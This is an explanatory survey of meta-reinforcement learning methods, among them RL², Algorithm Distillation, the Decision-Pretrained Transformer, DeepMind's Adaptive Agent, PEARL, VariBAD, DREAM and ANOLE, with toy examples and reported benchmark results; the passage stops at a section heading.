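The agent switches arms when pull 1 gives no payout, but not when pull 3 gives none, because the evidence from the first two pulls is still in memory. Its only weight, 1.39, never changes. Over five pulls, an agent using this rule gets 3.3 payouts on average, compared with 2.5 for an agent without memory and 4 for an agent that knows the good arm from the start.

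The weight in this example comes from Bayes' rule, but in RL² the outer loop has to learn an equivalent update by trial and error. The networks Duan and colleagues trained also had 256 hidden units, whereas this example uses a single number.

RL² came close to the best hand-designed methods on short problems. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, it collected an average reward of 83.5, compared with 82.8 for the Gittins index, which is Bayes-optimal for an endless version of the problem with discounting. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² fell behind, collecting 439 to the index's 464. The pattern was similar on small random MDPs, where RL² beat every hand-designed algorithm when a trial had 10 episodes but lost to several when it had 100.

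Duan and colleagues then trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index on the hardest bandit, and it matched the index's performance. The network could therefore represent a better learning algorithm than the one reinforcement learning had found.

### What transformers changed

A recurrent network has to compress the entire trial into a hidden state of fixed size, and it cannot recover information it drops. A transformer, the architecture behind language models, keeps a separate entry for each past step in its context. At every new step, it uses an operation called attention to compute how relevant each entry is and draw on the relevant ones. It can therefore use a reward from a thousand steps ago about as directly as the last one. But standard attention compares every pair of steps, so doubling the length of a trial roughly quadruples the computation.

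Transformers also learn well from recorded data, so imitation became a practical way to train agents to adapt, which reinforcement learning had done poorly in the 50-armed bandit.

### Algorithm Distillation: imitating a learner

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, first ran an ordinary RL algorithm from scratch on each of many training tasks. They saved its complete learning history, from the first aimless episodes to the last good ones. Then they trained a transformer to predict every action $a_t$ from the current observation $o_t$ and the history before it, $h_{t-1}$, by minimizing

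$$-\sum_t \log P_\theta(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, o_t).$$

The recorded agent keeps improving, so to predict its actions accurately, the transformer has to predict slightly better actions than the agent's recent ones rather than copy them. On a new task, the transformer acts, adds the result to its context, and predicts a slightly better policy. It repeats these steps without any change to its weights.

One test of Algorithm Distillation used a 9 × 9 grid in which an agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. Fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible tasks appeared in training, yet the model became nearly optimal on tasks that were mostly new. A control model with the same design, trained only on expert episodes, failed to explore in most of the environments, so the difference came from training on learning histories.

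The method needs the full history of an RL agent that succeeds on every training task. It also needs a long context. The first signs of learning appeared when the context covered about one episode, and near-optimal learning required two to four episodes. For this reason, Laskin and colleagues name long episodes as the main limitation.

The copy also tends to learn at the same pace as the original. Keeping only every tenth episode of the histories made it learn faster, because each improvement it predicted was then larger. Even so, the tests ran for 1,000 short episodes in the grid worlds and 160 in a 3D water maze, far more than a handful of attempts.

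Algorithm Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a learning algorithm, can be less tied to its training tasks than RL². In one bandit experiment, the reward was usually under odd-numbered arms in training and usually under even-numbered arms at test time. Algorithm Distillation did nearly as well as the textbook rule it had imitated, while RL² did badly. This is probably because RL² learned to favour odd arms by maximizing reward on the training tasks, whereas the textbook rule tries every arm.

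### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer: predicting the best action

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which learns to predict the best action in a given state from that state and some interaction data from the same task. Each training example includes the best action as the label. The interaction data can come from random play instead of a learning history.

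With little data, several actions could be best, so the network learns to spread its probability over them. On the circle, a perfectly trained DPT would divide the probability equally among the points not yet checked. It explores by sampling an action from these probabilities. Textbooks call this posterior sampling, which means drawing one task from the belief and acting as if it were the true one. Lee and colleagues proved that a slightly modified DPT does exactly this, assuming the network fits its training distribution perfectly.

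At test time, a DPT can start with an empty context and collect its own data, or it can work from a fixed dataset. In a 10 × 10 version of the dark room, Lee and colleagues gave a DPT records of random play with an average return of 1.1, and it earned 61.5 on goals absent from training. If the records contained the goal, the agent went straight there. Algorithm Distillation did worse with the same kind of data because it is designed to produce a policy better than the one in its context, which is not necessarily the best policy. DPT also solved the tasks faster when both methods had to collect their own data.

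The best action can be hard to know, so Lee and colleagues trained a standard RL agent on each of 80 training tasks and used the trained agents' actions as labels. This worked about as well as using the best actions.

| Method | Needs in training | Learns to produce | Can use on a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL² | Live access to the training tasks | Actions that raise the reward of the whole trial | Its own experience |
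| Algorithm Distillation | Complete learning histories from another RL agent | The next action of an improving learner | Its own experience, or a mediocre demonstration to improve on |
| DPT | Any interaction data, plus the best action in sampled states | The best action, given the data so far | Its own experience, or a fixed dataset, even a random one |

DPT does not learn to take actions that only gather information, such as asking a user a clarifying question, because its labels come from a policy that already has that information. Suppose a signpost on the circle pointed to the goal but gave no reward. Walking to the signpost is never the best action when the goal's location is already given, so a DPT would learn to ignore it. RL² could learn to read the signpost first, because doing so raises the reward of the trial.

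DPT seems to scale better than Algorithm Distillation. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) note that an earlier attempt to train Algorithm Distillation across many domains did well on its training tasks but generalized poorly. They trained a DPT with 928 million parameters on 209 tasks from ten domains, including robot hands, heating systems and driving, and kept 46 tasks for testing. With up to 2,500 steps of expert demonstration in its context, it matched the expert on the unseen driving tasks and reached 78% of expert performance on one set of energy-management tasks. On unseen robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, it scored 63% higher than the earlier model.

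In these results, the model learns from an expert's demonstrations, which is easier than learning from its own mistakes. The new tasks had to share their sensors and controls with a group of training tasks, because each group has its own input and output layers. Polubarov and colleagues also shuffle the context during training, so the model cannot distinguish old evidence from new. This is harmless while the task stays fixed, but it would be a problem if a user's preferences changed.

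### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

The largest test of the original method, reinforcement learning on whole trials, is the Adaptive Agent, or AdA. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained it in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world that the agent sees in first person. Each task combines a landscape, a goal such as holding a black cube, and rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, when a yellow sphere and a black cube come close, a rule might replace them with a purple cube. Some or all of the rules can be hidden, so the agent has to experiment, and some rules destroy objects it needs to reach the goal. The rules allow more than $10^{40}$ different tasks.

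An episode lasts 10 to 40 seconds, or 75 to 300 steps for the agent. Training trials had between one and six episodes. (Bauer and colleagues swap the words, calling each attempt a trial and the whole set an episode.)

AdA uses a Transformer-XL, a transformer that stores its earlier computations to look further back. The main single-player version kept 1,800 steps, enough for six of the longest episodes. An ordinary recurrent network of the same total size did not adapt in this world. Adding attention over a store of its past states recovered most of the transformer's performance, so attention seems to matter more than the rest of the transformer's design.

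**Curriculum.** Most randomly drawn tasks are too hard or too easy to teach the agent anything, so AdA used one of two curricula to select more useful ones. The first ran the agent and a policy that does nothing on each new task, and trained the agent on the task only if the two scores met certain conditions. The second, which worked better, kept an archive of tasks with high estimated regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. It measured regret only in the last episode of a trial, which favours tasks that are still unsolved after adaptation. Both did far better than uniform sampling. Mehta and colleagues also wanted their MAML curriculum to favour tasks that adaptation leaves unsolved, but they measured this less directly.

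**Distillation.** For the first four billion steps, AdA also learned to match the action probabilities of a smaller agent that had finished training. With distillation, a transformer with 265 million parameters clearly outperformed one with 23 million, but without it the larger model did worse. Distillation also helped when the student was the same size as its teacher, even after counting the teacher's experience as part of the student's training, perhaps because the student avoids poor behavior that agents otherwise learn early on.

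AdA did better with more episodes on over 80% of 1,000 test tasks from the same generator. The biggest gain came from going from one episode to two. Larger models scored higher, and their advantage grew with the number of episodes. For the same amount of computation, though, the largest model was not always the best choice. AdA could also use a demonstration in its first episode despite never training with one, but it did not fully match what it had seen.

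To compare AdA with people, Bauer and colleagues wrote 30 tasks by hand and recruited 100 players, who first completed 23 practice tasks. Both the players and AdA improved with more episodes, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as the players'. Some tasks that needed precise control were too hard for the players. People could solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA failed it. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand.

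The comparison supports a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. AdA needed about as many attempts as people did, but only after 100 billion steps of training in the same world. Some players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. Bauer and colleagues also used the 30 tasks to choose their best agent's settings, which gave it a small advantage. Still, no earlier reinforcement learning agent had adapted this quickly across such a wide range of tasks.

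### What AdA shows about choosing training tasks

The clearest finding is that training on more tasks helps. Bauer and colleagues trained identical models on a pool of 200 million tasks and on one of 25 billion. The larger pool gave higher test scores, especially on the tasks where the agent was weakest, and the gap was wider for the larger model. A big model can apparently overfit even to 200 million tasks. However, the larger pool had both more landscapes and more games, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

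Tasks need to be difficult as well as varied. In another comparison, between two task pools of the same size, increasing the model's size helped less when the tasks were simpler. Together with the results on curricula, this suggests generating many tasks, making some of them hard, and focusing training on those the agent can almost solve after adapting.

A huge pool of training tasks can still lack a particular skill, as the tool task shows. Bauer and colleagues found that human demonstrations could not make up for gaps in the task distribution either. Lee and colleagues' theoretical bound on DPT's losses grows in proportion to how much more common a task is in testing than in training, and it gives no guarantee for a task that never occurs in training.

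Nearly all the evidence for AdA comes from a single task generator. Results elsewhere are more modest. In *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026), more diverse training environments raised success on new Meta-World environments, but the new environments remained difficult for every method tested. Researchers have also applied the same approach to language models. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains them on games such as Minesweeper and tests them on others such as Mastermind.

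For personalization the lesson is awkward. XLand can produce another billion tasks on demand, but a company can't produce another billion users.

### METTA: a memory that keeps training

Transformers need more compute as trials get longer, and recurrent networks lose earlier information. *METTA* (Memory-Enhanced Test-Time Adaptation; Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) combines the two architectures and adds a small amount of training at test time. It has two kinds of memory.

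Within an episode, the memory is itself a small neural network, with weights $\mathcal{M}$. At each step, learned projections turn the latest state, action and reward into a key $\mathbf{k}_t$ and a value $\mathbf{v}_t$. The memory network $f_{\mathcal{M}}$ then takes one gradient step towards predicting the value from the key:

$$\mathcal{M}_t=\mathcal{M}_{t-1}-\eta_t\nabla_{\mathcal{M}}\,\tfrac12\big\lVert f_{\mathcal{M}_{t-1}}(\mathbf{k}_t)-\mathbf{v}_t\big\rVert^2 .$$

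The agent reads the memory by feeding in a third projection, the query, and passes the output to the policy. When an episode ends, the agent saves the final output as a summary and resets $\mathcal{M}$. Attention over these summaries carries information between episodes. With 25 episodes of 500 steps, the agent attends to at most 24 summaries instead of 12,500 steps.

METTA therefore sits between MAML and RL². Some of its weights change on a new task, but the gradient trains the memory to store what happened rather than to increase reward directly. The outer loop makes this storage useful by training the projections, the learning rate $\eta_t$ and the initial memory on whole trials.

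Najar and colleagues compared METTA with RL², MAML, two methods that infer a latent task variable (PEARL and VariBAD) and three transformer agents (TrMRL, ECET and AMAGO). METTA succeeded more than half the time on the unseen task families of Meta-World's ML10 and ML45 benchmarks, and led by as much as 40 percentage points. They also used a 7 × 7 maze with a reward only at the goal, and the table shows how the agents explored it after 1.5 million training steps.

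| Agent | Share of the maze visited | Overlap between consecutive episodes | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| METTA | 45% | 79% | 195 |
| TrMRL | 33% | 100% | 373 |
| ECET | 25% | 94% | 427 |

An overlap of 100% means that TrMRL visited the same cells every time, so a failed search did not change where it looked next.

Najar and colleagues switched off one part at a time, and these ablations make the Meta-World result harder to interpret. Turning off the test-time updates made little difference on ML10, while removing the episode summaries limited success on unseen tasks to about 30%. So the gains on new task families seem to come mostly from remembering earlier episodes. Agents in ML10 can also see the goal's position, so they only have to work out what kind of task they face. The test-time updates mattered when the goal was hidden, both in the maze and in a task of pushing an object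 to an unknown place. Without the updates, the agent still did worse than the full agent on the pushing task after 25 episodes.

The baselines ran with their default settings and the same limited number of training steps, so some of them might catch up with more tuning or training. METTA's speed advantage also depends on episode length. With 500-step episodes, its memory took 2.2 milliseconds per step, compared with 9.2 for TrMRL and 105 for ECET with 25 episodes. With very short episodes, TrMRL was faster, at about 0.6 milliseconds per step.

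### How adaptation through memory fails

Fixing the weights and plotting return against the episode number within a trial, averaged over many unseen tasks, is a better test of whether a memory works than the usual plot of return against training time. If the memory works well, the curve rises steeply and then levels off near the best achievable score.

**The memory is too short.** When a context window is full, the oldest steps drop out. On the circle, suppose the agent checks one of the eight points per episode and remembers only the last three. It then sometimes rechecks points it has already found empty. An agent with a full memory would always find the goal within eight episodes, but this one fails to about 20% of the time. The curve rises normally for the first few episodes, then bends at about the episode when the window fills. If a longer window makes the bend appear later, memory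 length was the cause. If the window is shorter than a single episode, the curve may be flat from the beginning, as it was for Algorithm Distillation with small contexts.

More memory helped AdA even when the whole trial already fitted into it. With trials of up to 1,500 steps, scores kept rising as the nominal memory grew from 1,800 to 4,200 steps. These nominal lengths assume that information passes from layer to layer inside the transformer, and the network seems to use directly stored entries more easily.

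**The task lies outside the training range.** Here the curve for unseen tasks starts low and stays nearly flat, while the curve for training tasks looks normal, so plotting only the training tasks hides the problem. When Najar and colleagues removed METTA's episode summaries, its performance barely changed on training tasks but dropped on new ones. In less extreme cases, the curve for unseen tasks still rises, but by less. Duan and colleagues trained RL² in small mazes, with two episodes per trial, and then tested it for five episodes in small and large ones. The table gives the average length of the successful walks.

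| Episode | Small mazes | Large mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 180 |
| 2 | 39 | 152 |
| 3 | 43 | 169 |
| 4 | 44 | 162 |
| 5 | 44 | 169 |

The second walk was no longer than the first in 92% of small mazes but only 71% of large ones. Even in small mazes, the agent sometimes forgot where the target was and searched for it again.

**The agent stops improving.** The same table shows this failure. The walks get shorter between the first and second episodes, then slightly longer. Training trials ended after two episodes, so training never rewarded the network for using a third. AdA trained on trials of up to six episodes and stopped improving after about 13. When Bauer and colleagues trained it on up to 24 and lengthened its memory to match, it kept adapting for more than half an hour. Longer training trials helped even with the original memory, but a longer memory alone did not help.

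This appears in a learning curve as a plateau somewhat beyond the length of the training trials. A plateau can also mean that the agent has reached the best possible score, so the plot needs a reference line. Bauer and colleagues used the score of an agent they had fine-tuned on the test tasks.

This failure is more serious for memory than for gradient steps, because a learned memory updates only in the ways it was trained to. An assistant meta-trained on five conversations per user would probably stop learning about someone soon after the fifth, even if its context had room for hundreds.

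## Adapting by inferring which task it is

A recurrent network trained with RL² has to learn what to store about a new task. Task-inference methods fix part of this in advance by giving the agent a latent task variable $z$, a short list of numbers that represents the task, and keeping a probability distribution over its possible values. The policy $\pi(a|s,z)$ depends on $z$ as well as the state $s$. On a new task, all the weights stay fixed and experience changes only the distribution over $z$.

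The outer loop trains the policy together with an *encoder*, a network that turns experience into that distribution. No one specifies in advance what $z$ should represent. On the circle, it would probably come to represent the direction of the goal, since the tasks differ only in that direction. PEARL and VariBAD, both from 2019, are still the standard examples. PEARL gives the policy one guess at the task, while VariBAD gives it the whole distribution.

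### PEARL: one guess per episode

Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019) introduced PEARL, short for "probabilistic embeddings for actor-critic RL", in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*. Its encoder looks at each step of experience separately. From the state, action, reward and next state, it produces a bell curve over $z$ with mean $\mu_n$ and variance $\sigma_n^2$. Multiplying the curves for all $N$ steps in the context $c$ gives the belief:

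$$q(z|c)\propto\prod_{n=1}^{N}\mathcal{N}(z;\mu_n,\sigma_n^2).$$

The product is another bell curve. Its precision (one divided by its variance) is the sum of the separate precisions, and its mean is the precision-weighted average of the separate means. Suppose one step gives a mean of 1 with variance 0.5, and another a mean of 2 with variance 1. The precisions are 2 and 1, so the combined curve has precision 3, variance 1/3 and mean 4/3. An uninformative step should get a large variance and so have little effect on the result. The order of the steps doesn't matter, which is reasonable as long as the task stays fixed. A recurrent encoder, which does use the order, performed about as well but took longer to train.

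The rest of PEARL is an *actor-critic* method. The actor is the policy, and the critic $Q(s,a,z)$ estimates the return that will follow an action. The critic and the encoder train together by lowering

$$\big[Q(s,a,z)-\big(r+\bar V(s',\bar z)\big)\big]^2+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|c)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big).$$

The first term compares the critic's estimate with the reward received plus the estimated value of the next state. The bars mark quantities that this update treats as fixed. Knowing the task makes returns easier to predict, so this term pushes the encoder to put useful information into $z$. The second term penalizes any departure from a standard normal distribution, which discourages the encoder from storing details that don't help.

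MAML and RL² are on-policy, but PEARL is *off-policy*, meaning that it stores old experience in a buffer and reuses it many times. Old data are a problem for the encoder because on a new task it will receive data from the current policy, which look different. PEARL therefore trains the actor and critic on the entire buffer but gives the encoder only recent data, refreshed every 1,000 training steps. When Rakelly and colleagues fed the encoder from the whole buffer instead, performance dropped significantly.

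On a new task, the agent draws a value of $z$ from the standard normal distribution and acts on it for a whole episode. It then adds that episode to the context, recomputes its belief and draws a new $z$ from it. This is posterior sampling, which a Decision-Pretrained Transformer also learns. Holding $z$ fixed for an episode makes the agent go all the way to a candidate goal instead of wandering near the start. When Rakelly and colleagues replaced the distribution with a single estimate, only the individual actions were still random, and the agent could not solve a navigation task with sparse rewards.

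PEARL's main achievement was reducing the number of samples needed for meta-training. On six simulated walking and running problems, it needed 20 to 100 times fewer than the on-policy methods MAML, RL² and ProMP. Its final returns were 50–100% higher on five of the six, measured after two episodes of adaptation and averaged over three random seeds. Four of the problems were tested on tasks not seen in training, in most cases 30 test tasks after 100 training tasks. The other two, in which the agent had to move either forwards or backwards, had no unseen test tasks.

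### Eight places to look

The circle with a hidden goal shows how much reward an agent loses by testing only one guess per episode. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be at any of eight evenly spaced points on the circle and stays there. The agent notices the reward as soon as it reaches the goal, and it keeps an exact belief about the goal's location. Walking from the centre to the edge takes one unit of time, an episode lasts ten units, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for each unit it spends at the goal.

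A posterior sampler picks one of the untried points and acts as if the goal were there. The best policy for that imagined task is to walk to the point and stay, so if the point is empty, the agent stands there until the episode ends. In the ideal case, the agent is equally likely to find the goal in any of the first eight episodes, so it needs $(1+2+\dots+8)/8=4.5$ episodes on average. An agent that forgot its earlier guesses would need eight on average.

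An agent that plans under uncertainty can walk to one of the eight points and then from neighbour to neighbour until it finds the goal. Visiting all eight means walking about 6.4 units, so it always finds the goal in the first episode.

| Episode | Average return, one guess per episode | Average return, sweep | Return if the goal is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 9 | 9 |
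| 4 | 4.5 | 9 | 9 |
| 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Total over all eight | 40.5 | 69.3 | 72 |

The advantage depends on the episode's length. If an episode allowed time to check only one point, as in the earlier version of this task, the sweep would be impossible and both agents would need 4.5 episodes.

### VariBAD: a policy that sees its own uncertainty

To sweep, the policy needs information about which points are still possible, which a single sampled guess doesn't contain. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) gives the policy the whole belief. A recurrent encoder updates the mean and variance of $z$ after every step, and the policy takes both as inputs alongside the state, so it can act differently when the belief is broad than when it is narrow.

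This replaces the original problem with a *Bayes-adaptive MDP*, in which the state combines the agent's position with its belief about the task. Checking a new point changes the belief, so it moves the agent to a different state even if the point is empty. If that state leads to higher returns later, ordinary reinforcement learning can credit the action that reached it. The Bayes-optimal policy gathers information only when doing so raises the expected return over the remaining time.

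VariBAD trains its encoder by prediction, where PEARL relies on the critic. A second network, the decoder, receives $z$ and has to predict the rewards, and in the general version also the state changes, of the entire trial $\tau$. At step $t$ the encoder has seen only the part $\tau_{:t}$, and the two networks train to raise

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z|\tau_{:t})}\big[\log p(\tau|z)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|\tau_{:t})\,\|\,q(z|\tau_{:t-1})\big).$$

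The first term scores the predictions. The second penalizes changes from the previous belief, so the encoder should revise the belief only when new evidence improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. The predictions must cover steps that haven't happened yet, which forces the encoder to represent uncertainty. The decoder isn't used at test time.

Without the decoder and its loss, VariBAD essentially becomes RL². Like RL², VariBAD trains the policy on the total reward of a whole trial, but Zintgraf and colleagues usually trained the encoder on the prediction loss alone. This made training faster and kept the two objectives from interfering with each other.

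Their first test was a 5 × 5 grid with a hidden goal, where agents trained for four episodes of 15 steps on each goal. From the second episode onwards, an exact Bayes-optimal agent did as well as one told where the goal was. VariBAD reached that level by the third episode, while posterior sampling took six. The gap between them resembles the one on the circle, with the grid's walls in place of the circle's edge. VariBAD learned the exact Bayes-optimal search in four of 20 training runs and RL² in none, although both came very close on average. When testing continued past four episodes, RL²'s returns fell but VariBAD's held steady, probably because its belief had settled on a goal and further data did not change it.

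On simulated running, only VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode. PEARL began to do well in the third episode, and before then it could spend a whole episode running the wrong way. However, PEARL needed far fewer training samples than VariBAD, which trained its policy on-policy. PEARL also trained faster on the cheetah direction task, taking roughly 24 hours compared with 48 for VariBAD and 60 for RL².

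These results are from 2019, and Hoppmann and Scholz note that other researchers often use PEARL as a benchmark for newer algorithms. The difference in exploration still matters because PEARL's wasted episodes are tolerable for a robot that can practice before its performance counts, but an assistant that can't practice first needs something closer to VariBAD, even if that takes more training.

### Why exploration has to be learned

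VariBAD's policy can represent a good search strategy, but the outer loop still has to find one. Gathering information increases reward only if the agent later uses it, but the agent can't learn to use information it never gathers. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem. For example, a robot chef has no reason to look for ingredients until it can cook, but it can't learn to cook until it finds them.

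Norman and Clune traced a similar failure to the reward an agent gives up while searching. The problem here arises even when the agent loses no reward by exploring in practice. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with a row of buttons. The agent presses one button in a practice episode and one in a scored episode. In each task, a different button gives a reward of 1 in the scored episode. Pressing one particular button in practice also reveals which task it is.

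The best plan is to press the informative button and then the one that gives a reward. At the start of training, though, the agent hasn't learned to use the information, so it usually scores 0 after pressing the informative button, and the outer loop trains it to avoid that button. If there are eight buttons and the agent presses one at random 10% of the time, it then tries the informative button in only one practice episode in 80, but it needs many such episodes to learn how to act on each task the button reveals.

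Posterior sampling avoids this problem, but it always acts as if it already knew the task. Like a Decision-Pretrained Transformer, it would therefore walk past a sign pointing to the goal without reading it, however accurate its belief about the task.

### Training exploration separately

Liu and colleagues' solution, DREAM, gives exploration and exploitation separate objectives. It needs a label for each training task, but the label can be an arbitrary number, so it is easy to supply. For example, a factory can number its training kitchens, and an online service can use its existing usernames.

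The exploitation policy trains with a code $z$ that an encoder computes from the label, so it can learn to cook in kitchen 12 without ever searching for anything. A penalty on the information in $z$ removes details that don't affect the reward, such as the colour of the walls. The exploration policy then earns a reward at each step for making this code easier to predict:

$$r_t^{\text{exp}}=\log q(z|\tau_{:t+1})-\log q(z|\tau_{:t})-c .$$

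Here $q$ is a decoder that predicts the code from the exploration episode so far, and $c$ is a small penalty per step. The label is useless on a new task, so the exploitation policy uses the decoder's prediction instead.

With eight equally likely goals and an exact belief, finding the first point empty raises the probability of the true goal from 1/8 to 1/7, which earns a reward of 0.13 before the step penalty. Reading a signpost raises it from 1/8 to 1 and earns 2.08. An agent that checks the points one by one also earns 2.08 in total by the time it knows the goal, because the gains add up to $\ln 8$ on any route. The signpost is therefore better only because of the step penalty.

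In the button example, the decoder quickly learns what the informative button reveals, because its training doesn't depend on the later choice. Liu and colleagues proved that in simple problems of this kind, RL² needs more samples than DREAM to find the best way to explore, by a factor that grows exponentially with episode length.

Liu and colleagues also tested DREAM in a grid world where four coloured buses led to different places in each task, and a map showed where they went. Each trial had one free exploration episode and one scored episode of 20 steps. DREAM learned to read the map and then take the right bus. Two methods related to RL² scored no higher than an agent that didn't explore at all, and VariBAD ended at the same level after about three million steps. For PEARL, they calculated the best score that posterior sampling could reach with a perfect belief. It was still below the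 optimum, because the sampler rode one bus and ignored the map. In a 3D world where the agent had to read a sign, only DREAM solved the task. Overall, they reported that DREAM achieved 90% higher returns than the existing methods.

Liu and colleagues designed these tests to require exploration that differs from the final behaviour, so the 90% figure would not hold for every problem. However, they have a good argument that the usual benchmarks couldn't reveal the difference. When tasks vary only in how fast a cheetah should run, trying one speed after another is the best way to explore. PEARL's early results came largely from such benchmarks.

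DREAM is one of several methods with a separate exploration policy. *MetaCURE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) also rewards this policy for gathering information that identifies the task. More recently, *Task-Specific Exploration in Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Task Reconstruction* (Stoican, Cangelosi and colleagues, 2026) trains an exploration policy to collect a small dataset that is informative enough to reconstruct the task. DREAM trains all its parts at the same time, but Stoican's published code trains the encoder and the exploration policy first, then the policy that performs the task. The task policy learns from a *meta-reward*, a learned reward meant to encourage adaptation.

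Stoican and colleagues report higher returns than existing meta-RL methods. More surprisingly, they found that adaptation was harder than earlier work had assumed even when agents received full information about the task and had nothing left to infer. Policies trained with the meta-reward did manage to adapt in this setting. Good exploration therefore solves only part of the problem, because a policy must also learn how to act on the information it has about the task.

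### Conflicting evidence and unfamiliar tasks

Under PEARL's formula for combining evidence, contradictions don't make the belief less certain, which is a weakness when feedback is mistaken or a user changes their mind. Suppose one step gives a mean of −2 and another a mean of 2, both with variance 1. The combined curve has mean 0, a value neither step supported, and variance 0.5, the same as if the two steps had agreed. Each added step can only raise the precision, and old evidence keeps its full weight unless the designer removes it from the context.

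VariBAD's recurrent encoder can in principle give recent evidence more weight, but its tasks never change partway through a trial during training, so training does not reward it for doing so. The stability that helped it after the fourth episode could therefore hurt its performance with a user whose tastes change.

Neither encoder is reliable on a task unlike those in training. Zintgraf and colleagues expect the belief update to be wrong on such a task, and the policy to act poorly on an unfamiliar belief. They suggest keeping the decoder after training and checking its predictions. Large errors on a new task would suggest that the agent needs more training, and this seems an easy check to run on a deployed agent.

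### Why sparse rewards weaken the encoder

An encoder can infer the task only as well as the evidence in its context allows. On the circle, a dense reward such as the negative distance to the goal can reveal the task after one step. If the agent steps from the centre in a direction that makes its distances to all eight points different, a single reward identifies the goal and provides all 3 bits of information the agent needs. If the agent is rewarded only at the goal, it gains 0.19 bits from visiting a point and finding no reward there, and none from the steps on the way.

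Sparse rewards also hinder meta-training. If the agent hardly ever reaches a goal, the critic can predict a return near zero for any value of $z$. The prediction error then gives PEARL's encoder no signal for distinguishing between tasks, while the penalty term pulls every belief back towards the standard bell curve. VariBAD's decoder can likewise predict "no reward" everywhere and almost always be right. Najar and colleagues saw VariBAD improve slowly in their maze, where only the goal gave a reward. They think this was probably because the agent had little information for updating its belief until it first reached the goal.

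Researchers have often avoided this problem by supplying dense rewards during meta-training. Rakelly and colleagues did so for a task in which a point had to find a goal on the edge of a semicircle, because learning from sparse rewards would have meant solving many hard search problems from scratch. Their method, PEARL, was then tested on new goals that gave a reward only when the point was nearby, and it began to adapt after about five episodes. It used roughly a million training steps, compared with 100 million for an earlier method.

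The same method worked in *MELD*, where a robot had to find the right button to push. In its first episode it tried each button until one gave a reward, and in the second it went straight to that button. It too had trained on dense rewards. In *Hindsight Task Relabelling*, Packer, Abbeel and Gonzalez try to remove the need for dense rewards by relabelling stored experience, so that a failed attempt at one task can serve as a useful example for another.

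The choice between the two kinds of exploration may also matter more when rewards are sparse. *Memory Sequence Length of Data Sampling Impacts the Adaptation of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2024) varied how training data are drawn from the buffer and found that, in sparse-reward tasks, the method based on Bayes-optimal exploration was more robust to these changes than the one based on posterior sampling.

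Human feedback is usually sparser than any of these rewards. If a user rates one reply in twenty, the other nineteen carry almost no evidence about what the user wants, and PEARL's encoder has to learn to give them almost no weight. If each unrated reply wrongly contributes a precision of 0.1, the nineteen together contribute 1.9, more than a rated reply that contributes 1.

Training on dense rewards in simulation and then adapting to occasional human ratings could still work, if someone can write a reward function for the training tasks. Comparisons between two attempts are harder to use because PEARL's encoder takes a reward for each step, which a comparison doesn't provide. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, warn that inferring the task from sparse rewards is already inefficient and inaccurate, and may get worse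 when comparisons are the only signal.

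## Adapting a policy when the new task gives no reward

Nearly all the methods so far, including MAML, RL² and PEARL, need a numeric reward on the new task. Grigsby and colleagues' hybrid trains partly without rewards, but it still needs them at test time to find the task vector whose predicted rewards best fit those received.

A person with a new robot might say which of two attempts was better, or start the job themselves and let the robot join in, but they won't enter a numeric reward after every step. Researchers have trained agents to adapt to both comparisons and human actions.

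If the training tasks have rewards, the agent can learn in advance which tasks are likely and how a user would judge its behaviour on each one. It then only has to use the user's answers to identify the new task among the likely ones, which takes far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

### Matching candidate tasks to a user's answers

Ren and colleagues call their method ANOLE, for "Adaptation with Noisy OracLE", where the oracle is whoever answers the questions. In meta-training, it learns a latent task variable $z$ for each training task and a policy that acts on $z$, much as PEARL does. It also learns a *preference predictor*, which takes $z$ and two clips of behaviour and predicts which clip a person with that task would prefer. The predictor sums a learned score over each clip and applies the Bradley–Terry model to the two totals. Its training labels come from comparing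 the clips' true rewards in the simulator.

ANOLE has no encoder. On a new task it works as follows.

1. Draw a pool of candidate values of $z$ from the region that the training tasks occupy.
2. Draw 100 random pairs of clips from stored experience and show the user the most useful pair.
3. Record which candidates predicted the user's answer wrongly, then return to step 2 until the questions run out.
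4. Run the policy with the candidate that has the fewest wrong predictions.

A shot here is one comparison. The agent doesn't have to practise the new task, because all the clips come from meta-training.

The hard part is choosing the pair. Eliminating half the candidates after each question works only if every answer is correct, because a single misclick could eliminate the true task. Mathematicians call this problem the *Rényi–Ulam game*, in which one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions, some of which may be answered incorrectly.

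ANOLE's solution is *Berlekamp's volume*, which Elwyn Berlekamp introduced in 1968 in work on sending messages over noisy channels. Suppose the agent can ask $N$ questions, of which it has asked $k$, and at most $E$ answers will be wrong. If $m_z$ of the answers so far contradict candidate $z$, its volume is

$$V(z)=\sum_{\ell=0}^{E-m_z}\binom{N-k}{\ell}.$$

The volume of a candidate $z$ is the number of ways the remaining answers could turn out if $z$ were the true task. A candidate that the answers have contradicted more than $E$ times has volume 0.

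### Four goals, five questions and one mistake

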